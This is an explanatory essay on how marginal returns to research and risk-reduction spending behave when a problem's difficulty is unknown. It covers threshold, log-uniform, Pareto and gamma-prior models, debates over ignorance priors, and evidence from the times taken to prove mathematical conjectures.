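# Marginal returns to research and risk reduction when a problem's difficulty is unknown

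## Marginal returns and problems of unknown difficulty

The marginal return to spending on a problem is the extra benefit, or extra chance of success, from one more unit of money or work at the present level of spending. The idea is easiest to apply where people can observe how output responds to input, as with fertiliser on a field. It is harder to apply to research and risk reduction, because people have to fund a fusion programme, the search for a proof or an effort to prevent a catastrophe before they know how much money or work success will require. Their best guess may be wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand.

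Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the central model for problems of unknown difficulty in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015. He had presented it earlier in an Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty* (2014). *Project overview* (2015) summarises the series. He started from the point that funders already choose between these problems, so they are already judging difficulty, whether or not they write those judgements down.

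The answers to three practical questions depend on how good those judgements are. How fast does the return on the next dollar fall as spending on such a problem grows? Does early money do an unusual amount of good when it goes to a neglected risk, one that few others fund? And what can a funder who can pay only for a first step learn from a full-solution cost, an estimate of what it would take to remove a risk entirely?

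### Total, average and marginal returns

Take a programme that prevents some kind of harm, with invented figures.

| Spending | Harm averted by this million | Total harm averted | Average per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 50 units | 50 units | 50 units |
| Second $1 million | 25 units | 75 units | 37.5 units |
| Third $1 million | 12 units | 87 units | 29 units |

Over three million dollars, the programme averts 87 units of harm, an average of 29 per million, or roughly $34,500 per unit. In the table, the first million averts 50 units, at $20,000 each, while the third averts 12, at about $83,000 each. Average cost, meaning total cost divided by total benefit, equals marginal cost only when every dollar averts the same amount of harm.

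The difference between average and marginal returns can change a decision. Suppose the funder has three million dollars and could also fund a rival programme that averts a steady 40 units per million. Putting one million into the first programme and two into the rival averts 130 units, 50 from the first and 80 from the rival. A funder who compared only averages would see that the first programme averts an average of 29 units per million if fully funded, give all the money to the rival, and avert 120 units.

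By contrast, someone who joins a field late overestimates their contribution if they judge it by the field's average. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, one additional person's work is worth 5 units, while the average across everyone in the field is close to 10, so a newcomer who goes by the average overstates their contribution about twofold. The field that deserves the most resources overall may therefore not be the best place for the next person if many people already work there. Effective Altruism Concepts also repeats an older illustration: water has a much higher average value than diamonds, but an extra diamond is worth more than an extra glass of water because diamonds are scarce. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, applies the same reasoning when it recommends charities by what additional donations would achieve.

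Returns often fall like this because people take the cheapest and most effective opportunities first. All-or-nothing problems are an exception, because they yield almost no benefit until they are completely solved. Half a bridge carries nobody across the river, and nearly all the benefit arrives with the last few girders. If engineers can estimate the bridge's cost, a funder can treat it as one purchase and compare the whole cost with the whole benefit, so the average return is the right figure to use. That comparison is difficult when nobody can estimate the cost of a complete solution.

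### Tasks of known cost and one-off problems

Cotton-Barratt uses giving a laptop to every child as his example of a task that would be hard but whose cost people can estimate fairly well, because it repeats one familiar operation many times. Someone who knows the price of a thousand laptops with delivery can estimate the cost of a hundred million, with some adjustment for bulk discounts and bad roads. Some knowledge work is similar. Pages of text differ, but a proofreader can estimate the time for one page moderately well and for a 100,000-word book quite well, because the slow and quick pages average out. In global health, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) puts insecticide-treated bednets in this group, because charities can scale up something whose cost-effectiveness they roughly know. It contrasts bednets with the search for a malaria vaccine as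 it stood in 2014.

A vaccine search is a one-off problem. Researchers need to solve it only once, and they have no set of closely similar problems from which to estimate the resources it will take. Research questions are the main examples of one-off problems, though a campaign to change a law can also be one. Breaking the problem into parts may not improve the estimate much, because one part may account for nearly all the difficulty, and finishing the others would then be only a small advance.

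The Goldbach conjecture involves both sorts of work. It holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, as 10 is 3 + 7. Christian Goldbach posed it in 1742, and the blog Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026) describes it as still unproven. Checking particular numbers takes a roughly predictable amount of work. A mathematician had checked every even number up to 100,000 by 1938, and supercomputers have since reached four million trillion without finding an exception. Anyone who wants to go further can estimate the computer time needed. But a larger number might still break the rule, so the checking is not a proof, and there is no obvious way to tell how much closer to a proof it has brought anyone, if at all. In March 2000 the publishers of a novel about the conjecture offered a million dollars for a proof, though nobody knew how much work one would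 take, and the prize was still unclaimed when the offer closed two years later.

### Difficulty as a threshold

Cotton-Barratt's model describes each problem by a single number, its difficulty D, which is the total resources that solving it turns out to take. The resources spent so far, z, include all the money and work that everyone has put in. The problem remains entirely unsolved until z reaches D, at which point it is completely solved.

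In practice, resources differ in quality, so a year of one researcher's time is not interchangeable with a year of another's, or with the equivalent in laboratory equipment. The same team with the same budget might also succeed earlier or later depending on luck. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged both points and thought that allowing for them would not change expectations by much, though he left closer examination for later work.

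A recent case suggests that the first point can matter a lot. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas of the field. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check each logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

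D is enormous here if it is measured in mathematicians' working years since 1859, but it might be modest if it includes only the resources used in the last, successful push. The main resource in that push was not available to buy in 2020. Mathematicians are also still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, two very different mixtures of resources reached the same threshold within months of each other, which would give some support to treating difficulty as a property of the problem. However, this would be only one case, and both proofs came after the same 167 years of groundwork.

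The threshold also leaves out partial solutions. Six weeks before the full proof, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called that result "a colossal shock". Outside mathematics, success is often partial. A vaccine that protects half the people who take it is well worth having, and so is a measure that halves the chance of a disaster. The threshold therefore fits a proof better than it fits most risks, and a funder should be slower to apply it where half a solution brings roughly half the benefit.

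### From a step to a curve

Once D is known, a graph of the share of the problem solved against total resources stays at zero until resources reach D, then jumps to 100% and stays there. It looks as if the dollar at the jump solved the whole problem and the dollars before it achieved nothing.

Nobody knows in advance at what level of spending the chance of success will jump. Suppose a funder thinks a problem is equally likely to take $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. Each figure gives a graph with a step in a different place. Averaging the four graphs produces a staircase, in which the chance of success is 25% once spending reaches $10 million, 50% at $100 million, 75% at $1 billion and 100% at $10 billion. With four hundred more closely spaced guesses, the steps would be so small that the graph would look like a smooth curve, and almost every extra dollar would add a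 little to the chance of success. The problem is still all-or-nothing, but the funder's estimate of the chance of success rises gradually because the required spending is unknown.

The four guesses make up a probability distribution, which is a list of the values that an unknown quantity might take, with a probability for each value or range of values. For an all-or-nothing problem worth V when solved, the expected benefit of having spent z is

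expected benefit = V × (probability that D is no greater than z),

and the marginal return is the amount by which this rises when z grows by one unit. So in the example the first 25 percentage points of success cost $10 million, or $0.4 million per point. The next 25 cost another $90 million, or $3.6 million per point, and the last 25 cost $9 billion, or $360 million per point.

Uncertainty does not by itself make returns fall. They fall in the first version of the example because each of the funder's guesses is ten times the one before, so each equal gain in probability needs a larger sum than the last. If the four guesses had been $2.5 billion, $5 billion, $7.5 billion and $10 billion, each further 25 points would have cost the same $2.5 billion, and the return would have stayed level up to $10 billion.

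A logarithmic scale is the natural way to draw beliefs of this kind. On an ordinary axis one metre long, with $10 billion at the far end, $1 billion sits at 10 centimetres, $100 million at 1 centimetre and $10 million at 1 millimetre, so three of the four amounts fall in the first tenth of the axis. A logarithmic axis gives equal distance to equal ratios, so the four amounts are evenly spaced. The base-ten logarithm of a number is how many tens are multiplied together to make it. For example, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 1,000 is 10 × 10 × 10. Formulas in this field mostly use natural logarithms, which have a base of about 2.718 and differ from base-ten logarithms only by a constant factor.

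Cotton-Barratt offers a rough test of whether someone is uncertain enough for this picture to apply. A person has no good idea of the order of magnitude of the difficulty D if there is no figure X for which they would put more than a 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X. The 30% is adjustable, but at that threshold three neighbouring tenfold ranges can hold at most 90% of the probability, so the person's beliefs must span more than a factor of 1,000. He argues that such a person's probability distribution for D will usually be a single smooth, broad hump on a logarithmic scale. Over a limited range the hump is nearly flat, or approximately log-uniform, so each doubling of total resources within that range adds about the same chance of success.

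The curve doesn't have to reach 100%, because some problems have no solution. A funder who suspects that a problem is unsolvable should assign some probability to its never being solved, and that probability should be close to 100% for a perpetual motion machine.

### Returns expected beforehand and returns observed afterwards

Economists call a return calculated in advance *ex ante* and one measured after the results are in *ex post*. For a single all-or-nothing problem, the two differ sharply. A funder who spends the first $10 million in the example above buys a 25% chance of a solution, but ends up with either a solution or nothing. Neither outcome would prove the estimate right or wrong. With many separate problems the gap can narrow, because many small steps at different places add up to a nearly smooth curve even in the historical record. Cotton-Barratt adds the condition that no single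 discovery can be much larger than the rest, or the record will jump when that discovery arrives.

An expected return can therefore look precise while resting on beliefs that no single outcome can confirm. Cotton-Barratt estimates the return on nuclear fusion research using his own rough inputs: $5 billion a year of spending, benefits of $1,000 billion a year from a working technology, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level. His simplest formula divides half of the $1,000 billion by the $5 billion, then by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), which gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. The formula assumes, among other things, that other funders carry on regardless. He took the result as a sign that the world may be spending too little on fusion, and as a reason to redo the calculation with better numbers.

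The result depends much more on the yearly benefit than on the difficulty of fusion. A tenfold mistake about the yearly benefit changes the result tenfold. If the even chance came only at a thousand times present spending, the divisor would be 6.9 and the answer about $14, so a tenfold mistake about the difficulty changes the result by a third.

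## The chance that a little more work solves a single problem

A funder deciding whether to continue with a problem needs its success rate after failure, which is the chance that the next unit of work succeeds, given that all work so far has failed. Statisticians call this the hazard rate and use it for any event people wait for. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) compares this rate for atoms, people and technologies. An atom's chance of decaying in the next second does not change with age, while a person's chance of dying in the next year rises with age. Cook argues that a technology's chance of disappearing falls as it gets older. In the simplest version of his model, a technology twice as old is half as likely to disappear in the next year.

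An unsolved problem could resemble any of these. In the threshold model, the chance that a little more work solves it depends on what the funder believed about the difficulty D before the work began.

### From ignorance of scale to a power law

Cotton-Barratt begins with someone who knows essentially nothing about how difficult the problem is, not even whether solving it would cost closer to a thousand dollars or a billion. The shape of that person's belief about the difficulty should be the same whether they count in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Statisticians call such a belief scale-free.

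This requirement is quite restrictive. Suppose the person thinks D is 80% as likely to lie between $2 million and $4 million as between $1 million and $2 million. Doubling the unit of money changes these ranges to $4–8 million and $2–4 million, so the 80% must apply there too, and at every later doubling. A belief in which each doubling of difficulty multiplies the probability by the same factor is a power law. Its density (the probability per dollar) is proportional to 1/D^(1+a), where the shape parameter a sets how quickly the probability falls as difficulty rises. In the 80% example, a is about 0.32.

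On its own, a power law of this kind is not a usable probability distribution, because the probabilities near zero add up to infinity. Failure so far removes that difficulty. If people have spent z without success, D must be greater than z, so the funder deletes everything below z and scales up the rest until it adds to 100%. The result is a Pareto distribution:

chance that D exceeds t, given failure up to z = (z/t)^a

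success rate after failure = a/z

After *z* units of work, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/*z*, and each 1% rise in the total brings roughly an *a*% chance of success. The chance that the next doubling of the total solves the problem is 1 − 2^(−*a*), however much work has already been done. That chance is 50% if *a* is 1 and 29% if *a* is 0.5.

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) proposes this model for artificial general intelligence. Fallenstein and Mennen applied it to the time until researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained, a point they compared to an aircraft starting to taxi. Their main practical conclusion, quoted in a notice from the research institute that published the paper (MIRI, *New Paper*), is that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median.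 This follows because a/z is largest immediately after the present.

The rate falls even without a fixed threshold. Suppose success is partly luck, and every million dollars has the same chance of solving the problem, but the funder doesn't know whether that chance is 10%, 1% or 0.1% and considers them equally likely. The first million then has a 3.7% chance. After ten failures the 10% figure looks less plausible, and the next million has a chance of about 2%. After a hundred failures it has about 0.36%. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that things with longer pasts can be expected to have longer futures even when their true hazard rate is constant or rising, provided that people are uncertain how large it is. This partly answers the worry that a single number D leaves out luck.

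The weak point of the Pareto model is the choice of a, because ignorance of scale is compatible with many values. Cotton-Barratt could see no way to work out the right one from first principles, and suggested estimating it from a very broad class of solved problems. The value of a determines how much further spending to expect. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that a power law follows if expected remaining life is proportional to present age. Applied to difficulty, the expected further cost after spending z is z/(a − 1), so if a is 2, a funder who has spent $10 million should expect to spend $10 million more. If a is 1 or less, extremely hard cases are likely enough to make the average further cost infinite, and the median is a better guide. If a is 0.5, for example, the median total cost is four times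 the amount already spent.

### A range with two ends

Most funders can name an amount that would be too small and another that would probably be enough. The log-uniform model uses these as a lower bound x and an upper bound y, and gives equal probability to equal ratios in between. It is the power law with a set to zero and both ends cut off. *Ignorance pdfs*, a set of course notes, makes the same connection: complete ignorance of scale within an allowed range amounts to a uniform distribution on the logarithm. Three formulas follow for any z between x and y:

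chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

marginal chance of success at z, seen from the start = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

success rate after failure up to z = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose a problem's difficulty lies somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion. The upper bound is 10,000 times the lower one, and ln(10,000) is 9.21. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches $100 million is ln(100)/ln(10,000), or 50%, even though $100 million is only 1% of the upper bound. Each doubling of total spending adds ln(2)/9.21, or 7.5 percentage points.

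Suppose researchers spend $10 million and fail. Before they started, the chance that the next million would solve the problem was 1/(10 × 9.21), or 1.09%. There was also a 25% chance that the first $10 million would be enough. The failure rules that out, so the funder has to scale up the remaining possibilities from 75% to 100%. Dividing 1.09% by 0.75 gives 1.45%, the same result as the success-rate formula. If the researchers have still failed after spending $1 billion, the formula gives the next million a chance of 1/(1,000 × 2.30), or about 0.043% (one in 2,300).

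The rate is 1.45% only at the start of the eleventh million. It falls as more is spent, so the chance averaged over that million is 1.38%. The difference is small whenever the extra spending is small compared with z.

Total spending rose a hundredfold between these two points, but the success rate fell only 33-fold, because the failures ruled out the lower difficulties and the total probability of 100% is now spread over a narrower range. Even so, the problem looks harder after each failure. The median difficulty rises from $100 million at the start to about $316 million after $10 million of failure and about $3.2 billion after $1 billion.

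In the log-uniform formula, 1/ln(y/z) takes the place of a in the Pareto formula. It equals 0.145 after $10 million of spending and 0.43 after $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people will find the width of the range easier to estimate than a shape parameter, because they can think about it in familiar terms.

### Close to the upper bound

The success rate falls until z reaches y/e, where e is about 2.718, and then rises as z approaches y. The rate is lowest at y/e because z × ln(y/z) is largest there. In the example, this is about $3.7 billion, where the next million has a 0.027% chance of success. The chance rises to 0.029% after $5 billion and 0.105% after $9 billion.

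The rising rate is not a good reason for a funder to be optimistic. It rises because the model assumes the problem cannot cost more than $10 billion to solve, so after $9 billion of failure, the model gives a 100% chance that the next billion will solve it. But the $10 billion limit was a guess, and a funder who has spent $9 billion without solving the problem has good reason to doubt it.

Comparison with a belief that has no sharp bound shows how much of the rise comes from the bound. A log-normal belief is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The one in the table below is centred at $100 million and is about as narrow as it can be while still passing Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance, under which no tenfold range holds more than 30% of the probability. About 88% of its probability lies between $1 million and $10 billion. The Pareto belief has *a* = 0.145, so that it agrees with the log-uniform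 belief after $10 million. Each figure in the table is the chance of success per extra million dollars at that point.

| Spent without success | Log-uniform | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.45% | 1.27% | 1.45% |
| $100 million | 0.22% | 0.27% | 0.145% |
| $1 billion | 0.043% | 0.045% | 0.0145% |
| $5 billion | 0.029% | 0.012% | 0.0029% |
| $9 billion | 0.105% | 0.007% | 0.0016% |

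From $10 million to $1 billion, the log-uniform and log-normal figures are within about a quarter of each other, a difference much smaller than the error in any realistic estimate of them. At $9 billion, the log-uniform figure is about fifteen times the log-normal one. A log-normal success rate rises to a peak and then declines, as *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) explains in a study of how long stored facts remain current. In this example the peak comes at about $13,000, so the rate falls throughout the range that matters.

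The Pareto figures fall faster than the others because the parameter *a* stays fixed. After $1 billion of spending, the Pareto figure is a third of the log-uniform one. At high spending, a funder should prefer something like the Pareto figures if they think the problem might easily cost $100 billion or $1 trillion to solve, but not if they have good reason to expect an answer by $10 billion.

### Which mistakes change the answer

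Errors in the upper bound y, which may be the least reliable number in the calculation, usually matter little because y enters through a logarithm. If the true upper bound were $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the success rate after spending $10 million without success would be 1.09% instead of 1.45%. At $1 trillion, a hundred times the original guess, it would be 0.87%.

The chance becomes more sensitive to y as z approaches y. After $1 billion has been spent without success, the chance is 0.043% if the upper bound is $10 billion, but 0.144%, more than three times as high, if it is $2 billion. So a rough guess at y is good enough early in the work on a problem, but much less so after long and expensive work.

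The lower bound x drops out of the success rate once spending has passed it, but spending may not have passed it. Suppose the problem can't be solved for less than $50 million and the funder has spent $10 million. The next million then has no chance of succeeding, and an estimate of 1.45% is wrong by more than any correction to y could produce. The error is proportionally smaller for larger sums. Raising total spending to $100 million has a 13% chance of success instead of the 33% that the original range implies, and raising it to $1 billion has a 57% chance instead of 67%.

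People can often see that no solution is near. Cotton-Barratt points out that someone may have no good idea how hard fusion is and still be almost certain that an extra $100 today will not solve it today. In the running example, after $10 million has failed to solve the problem, the formula gives the next $100 about one chance in 690,000 of solving it, which is absurdly high if the team hasn't yet built anything to test. He thinks this error matters less than it seems to when estimating the long-run effect of extra money, because an extra dollar can also help by bringing a later success forward.

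A simple fix is to set the chance of success to zero for an initial period and use the ignorance model only after that. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* forecasts artificial general intelligence from little more than the effort researchers had put in by the end of 2020. It notes that an analyst could extend the method in this way to someone who sees that success will not come in the next six years but doesn't know what happens afterwards. The forecaster then has to justify the length of the initial period, which takes some knowledge of the problem.

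A researcher may also learn more from a failed attempt than that D is greater than z. The failure can raise the probability that no solution exists, or change the researcher's view of the rival approaches. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models the second effect.

### Known minimum costs and known slow methods

Cotton-Barratt gives two cases in which a person can be very uncertain about difficulty and still not expect logarithmic returns.

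The logarithmic pattern changes at first if the problem includes a predictable cost on top of the unknown one. Suppose that finding a treatment could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, with every doubling within that range equally likely to contain the true cost, and that testing it will cost another $50 million. The total can't be less than $51 million, so the chance of a finished treatment is zero up to that point. The next $9 million raises it to 25%. Doubling spending from $50 million to $100 million adds 42 percentage points, and later doublings add 12, then 9, then 8, returning to nearly the 7.5 points of the original example once spending is far above the minimum.

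A funder who applied the simple formula to the first $10 million would expect a quarter of the possible benefit from it, even though that money could not yet complete anything. This error matters less if researchers can find out whether the treatment exists before they pay for the test, because the funder can then commit to the search alone and decide about the $50 million later.

In the other case, people know a slow method that is sure to work and are looking for a faster one. Suppose the slow method costs $1 billion. The 25% probability that the original example puts above $1 billion then moves to exactly $1 billion. The chance of success rises logarithmically to 75% as spending approaches $1 billion, then jumps to 100%. The high return near the end is real here because people know how to finish the job. In the plain log-uniform model, the upper bound is only a guess, so the late rise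 in returns deserves much less trust.

In the slow-method case, a single total z can also mislead, because money spent looking for a shortcut may contribute nothing to the slow method. A team that has spent $900 million on failed shortcuts might still need to spend the whole $1 billion on the slow method, in which case another $100 million would not guarantee success. The chance of success jumps when spending on the slow method itself reaches $1 billion, so a funder has to track the two kinds of spending separately.

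### Can ignorance supply a distribution?

The choice of a logarithmic scale affects the answer more than anything else so far. Three analysts could each say they were only expressing their ignorance, yet give very different chances of success by $100 million. The first considers every cost between $1 million and $10 billion equally likely and gets about 1%. The second considers the share of the problem that $1 million would solve, treats every share from one ten-thousandth to the whole as equally likely, and gets 99%. The third uses a log-uniform distribution over cost and gets 50%.

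The physicist Edwin Jaynes offered a way to choose between them. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968) starts from the principle that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Jaynes imagines two observers who measure how often some event occurs, using watches that run at different speeds. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, he argues, they have the same information, so each must use the same function for the rate measured on their own watch. Their probabilities must also agree, because they are describing the same events. Only a density proportional to 1 divided by the rate meets both conditions. If one analyst measures a problem's difficulty, D, in dollars and another measures it in thousands of dollars, the same argument gives a density proportional to 1/D, which is the log-uniform belief.

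Jaynes acknowledged that without bounds, the probabilities under 1/D don't add up to any finite number, and he wrote that such a distribution "does not strictly represent any realistic state of knowledge." He argued that real people are ignorant only over some range, and that the result holds within that range. This suits the log-uniform model well, but it means the funder has to know enough to set the bounds x and y. If y grows without limit, the success rate 1/(z × ln(y/z)) shrinks towards zero, so an entirely ignorant funder would see no chance that any finite sum solves the problem.

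The philosopher John Norton rejects the argument at an earlier step. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), he points out that the two observers know how their units compare. If one counts in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first figure will be a sixtieth of the second. Their positions are therefore not perfectly alike, and Jaynes must also assume that this difference doesn't matter. That is plausible, but Norton thinks an argument from pure ignorance should not have to rely on it.

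Norton holds his own arguments to a stricter standard, and his example is a glass of wine and water in which the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The probability that there is more water than wine is two-thirds if all ratios of water to wine are equally likely, but one-third if all ratios of wine to water are. The two descriptions are symmetric, so nobody has grounds for preferring one. A density proportional to 1/x avoids the contradiction, but he notes that arbitrarily many other densities do too.

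The same holds for the example of $1 million to $10 billion. If "dollars per problem" and "problems per dollar" must give the same answer, the chance of success by $100 million is 50%. This requirement doesn't make the distribution flat on a logarithmic scale, since the log-normal belief in the table also meets it. Showing that the distribution is flat requires the argument about changing units, which Norton disputes.

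Norton then shows that greater ignorance makes the problem worse, because it adds symmetries and no single probability distribution can satisfy them all. He concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. A completely ignorant person would have the same degree of belief in "between $1 million and $10 million" as in "between $1 million and $10 billion", though the wider range contains the narrower one. Nobody could calculate an expected return from such beliefs.

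Norton's case seems the better of the two as an argument about complete ignorance, but it matters less for the practical model because funders are never completely ignorant. They know what similar projects have cost, roughly how much people have spent on this one, and that solving the problem is unlikely to cost either $5 or more than the world's total income. Cotton-Barratt's argument from a smooth, broad hump doesn't need Jaynes, and in his example a flat line stays within about a factor of two of the hump over its central range. His argument rests on a claim about what people believe. Funders can check that claim by asking whether they would bet at even odds that the cost is between $1 million and $10 million rather than between $1 billion and $10 billion, since the log-uniform belief treats those ranges as equally likely.

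That check matters because the chance of success depends heavily on the belief chosen. If all dollar figures are equally likely, and $10 million has failed to solve the problem, the next million has a 0.01% chance of solving it, about 1/145 of the chance under the log-uniform belief.

### What solved conjectures can show

Past problems might settle which belief is reasonable. In the comments on the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt replied that he hadn't really been defending the Pareto and referred them to Fallenstein and Mennen.

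Mathematics has the best records of how long problems take to solve. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) covers 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of which had been settled. A constant 1% chance of proof each year fits most of the data, which means an average wait of 100 years. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a similar list and also finds that a constant rate fits well. She estimates that half of all conjectures remain open after 117 years, which means about a 0.6% chance of resolution each year.

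These results don't rule out a falling success rate, because both studies measured years and the models concern total work. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If the yearly work on each old conjecture also grew by 2% a year, total work on it would eventually double about every 35 years. At a 1% chance per year, each doubling would then have a 29% chance of bringing a proof, as in a Pareto distribution with a at 0.5. If the additional mathematicians worked on the new conjectures instead, yearly work on each old one stayed level, and the chance per unit of work was constant. Nobody recorded how mathematicians divided their time, so the dates fit either account.

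The statistical fit doesn't show which model is right either. Hisano and Sornette compared a constant rate with a log-normal distribution and two others, and found no significant difference in how well they fit the data. They also suspected that the list omits many conjectures that mathematicians proved within a few years or decades, because a conjecture usually becomes famous by resisting proof. Omitting those quick proofs could hide a high early success rate.

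## What failed attempts reveal

When every million dollars has the same unknown chance of solving a problem, the estimated chance still falls after failure, as in the earlier example with three possible rates. A probability distribution over all positive rates has the same effect and gives a simpler formula.

### A constant rate that nobody knows

Let λ be the success rate per unit of work, which stays the same throughout. The chance that z units of work all fail is then e^(−λz). Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a rate with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

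λ^(k−1) × e^(−bλ).

The shape k and the rate parameter b describe the funder's starting belief, and the average of λ under that belief is k/b. After z units of failure, the funder multiplies the density by e^(−λz), which gives λ^(k−1) × e^(−(b+z)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with b + z in place of b. It follows that

success rate after failure = k/(b + z)

chance that z units all fail = (b/(b + z))^k

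*Objective Bayesian Analysis for the Lomax Distribution* (Ferreira, Gonzales et al., 2016) derives the same curve from a gamma-distributed rate and describes it as a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. Once z is much larger than b, the success rate is close to k/z, which is the Pareto result with k in place of a. An unknown rate therefore also gives returns that fall roughly as 1/z.

The two models differ at low spending. If k is 1 and b is $10 million, the success rate starts at 10% per million, falls to 5% after $10 million of failed spending, and reaches 1% after $90 million. As failed spending rises from $1 million to $2 million, the rate falls only from 9.1% to 8.3%, whereas a pure 1/z rule would halve it. In this model, the first dollar is no more productive than the funder's starting estimate, k/b, however few people have worked on the problem.

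The marginal chance of success falls faster when estimated before any money is spent. In the example, the problem has only a 10% chance of still being open after $90 million, so the marginal chance at that point is 0.1% per million, instead of the 1% that applies if the problem is known to be still open. With k at 1, planned returns eventually fall as 1/z². They are close to logarithmic only if k is close to zero.

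A small k means that the funder is very unsure of the rate, and an unsure funder learns more from failure. Three funders might all start with an average rate of 10% per $1 million but have k values of 10, 1 and 0.1, and so b values of $100 million, $10 million and $1 million. After $90 million of failure, their estimates are 5.3%, 1% and 0.11%. The highest is almost fifty times the lowest, so an estimate of the starting rate is of little use without some idea of how sure the funder is of it.

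Failure alone cannot show that the success rate is zero. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same update to equipment breakdowns. If nothing breaks in E years of operation, the 95% upper limit on the breakdown rate is about 3/E, so showing that the rate is below 1% a year takes around 300 machine-years without a breakdown. By the same arithmetic, $300 million of failed research just rules out a success rate of 1% per million. At a rate slightly below that, the next $100 million would still have a better than even chance of success.

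### When the problem may be impossible

A gamma belief puts no probability on a rate of exactly zero, so a funder who thinks that a problem may have no solution has to add that possibility separately. Let q be the starting probability that the problem is solvable, and F the chance that a solvable problem would have resisted all the work so far. Then

probability of impossibility after failure = (1 − q) / (1 − q + q × F).

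The table assumes k = 1, b = $10 million, and an initial 20% chance that the problem is impossible.

| Spent without success | Success rate per million if solvable | Probability that it is impossible | Overall success rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| $10 million | 5% | 33% | 3.3% |
| $90 million | 1% | 71% | 0.29% |
| $990 million | 0.1% | 96% | 0.004% |

The overall rate falls much faster than 1/z, because failure lowers both the chance that a solution exists and the rate at which work would find it. How fast it falls again depends on k. After $90 million of failure, the funder with k at 10 would think the problem was 99% likely to be impossible, because they were fairly sure that a solvable problem would have been solved by then. The funder with k at 0.1 would have raised their probability only from 20% to 28%, because they already thought that a solvable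 problem might be extremely slow to solve.

A commenter on the Global Priorities Project's essay described an engineer who sees a 25% chance that a bridge design is possible and expects that figure to fall below 10% after a given period of failed work. These estimates are consistent only if the engineer thinks that the work would have at least a two-thirds chance of producing the design if it were possible. People who say they will "know soon enough" whether something can be done are making the same kind of claim, often a strong one.

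As a shortcut, another comment in the same discussion recommends calculating the value of the next piece of work as if the problem were solvable, then multiplying by the current probability that it is. This works for a decision made today if the funder has kept the probability up to date. Someone who still used 80% after $90 million of failure would put the chance of success from the next $1 million at 0.8%, nearly three times too high.

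### Experiments that end in giving up

Economists have a standard account of when a run of failures should end a project. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies people who divide their effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that either pays out at random times or never pays. Such a choice is usually called a "bandit", after slot machines. One example is an oil company deciding between an established site and an unexplored one.

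Each stretch without a payoff lowers the company's belief that the new site is good, and the first strike raises it to certainty. Keller and colleagues show that a single decision-maker should stay with the risky option until the belief reaches a cut-off, and then leave for good:

cut-off = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

In this formula, s is the yearly payoff of the safe option, g is the average yearly payoff of a good risky option, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good risky option pays out.

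Suppose the old site yields 1 a year, a good new site would yield an average of 4 a year from about one strike a year, and the company discounts the future at 10% a year. The company should then give up when the chance that the new site is good falls to 2.9%. If that chance starts at 50%, the company drills for about three and a half years without a strike before giving up. If it considered only the coming year's income, it would leave at 25%, after about 13 months. Below 25%, the company expects to earn less from drilling than it would at the old site, but a strike would show that the new site is good and could bring in more for many years.

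The company never comes back, because it learns nothing more about the new site once it has left. Leaving may also be a mistake, since in the example a good site has a 3% chance of producing nothing in those three and a half years. The company accepts that risk because it could never be certain the site was bad, however long it stayed.

### A bad idea or a hard problem

The oil company has one risky option and only one thing to learn about it. Researchers can usually try another method, so when an attempt fails they have to judge whether the method was wrong or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, by Nicholas Wu of Microsoft Research, models both uncertainties together.

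In Wu's model, a solver has one unit of effort per unit of time and receives a prize of 1 for solving the problem. The solver starts with no approaches and can create one at any time at a cost c. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others, and the solver can't tell which. Effort on a flawed approach never succeeds. Effort on a valid one succeeds at a constant rate, which is higher if the problem is easy. The difficulty is the same for every approach. The solver discounts the future, so a later prize is worth less.

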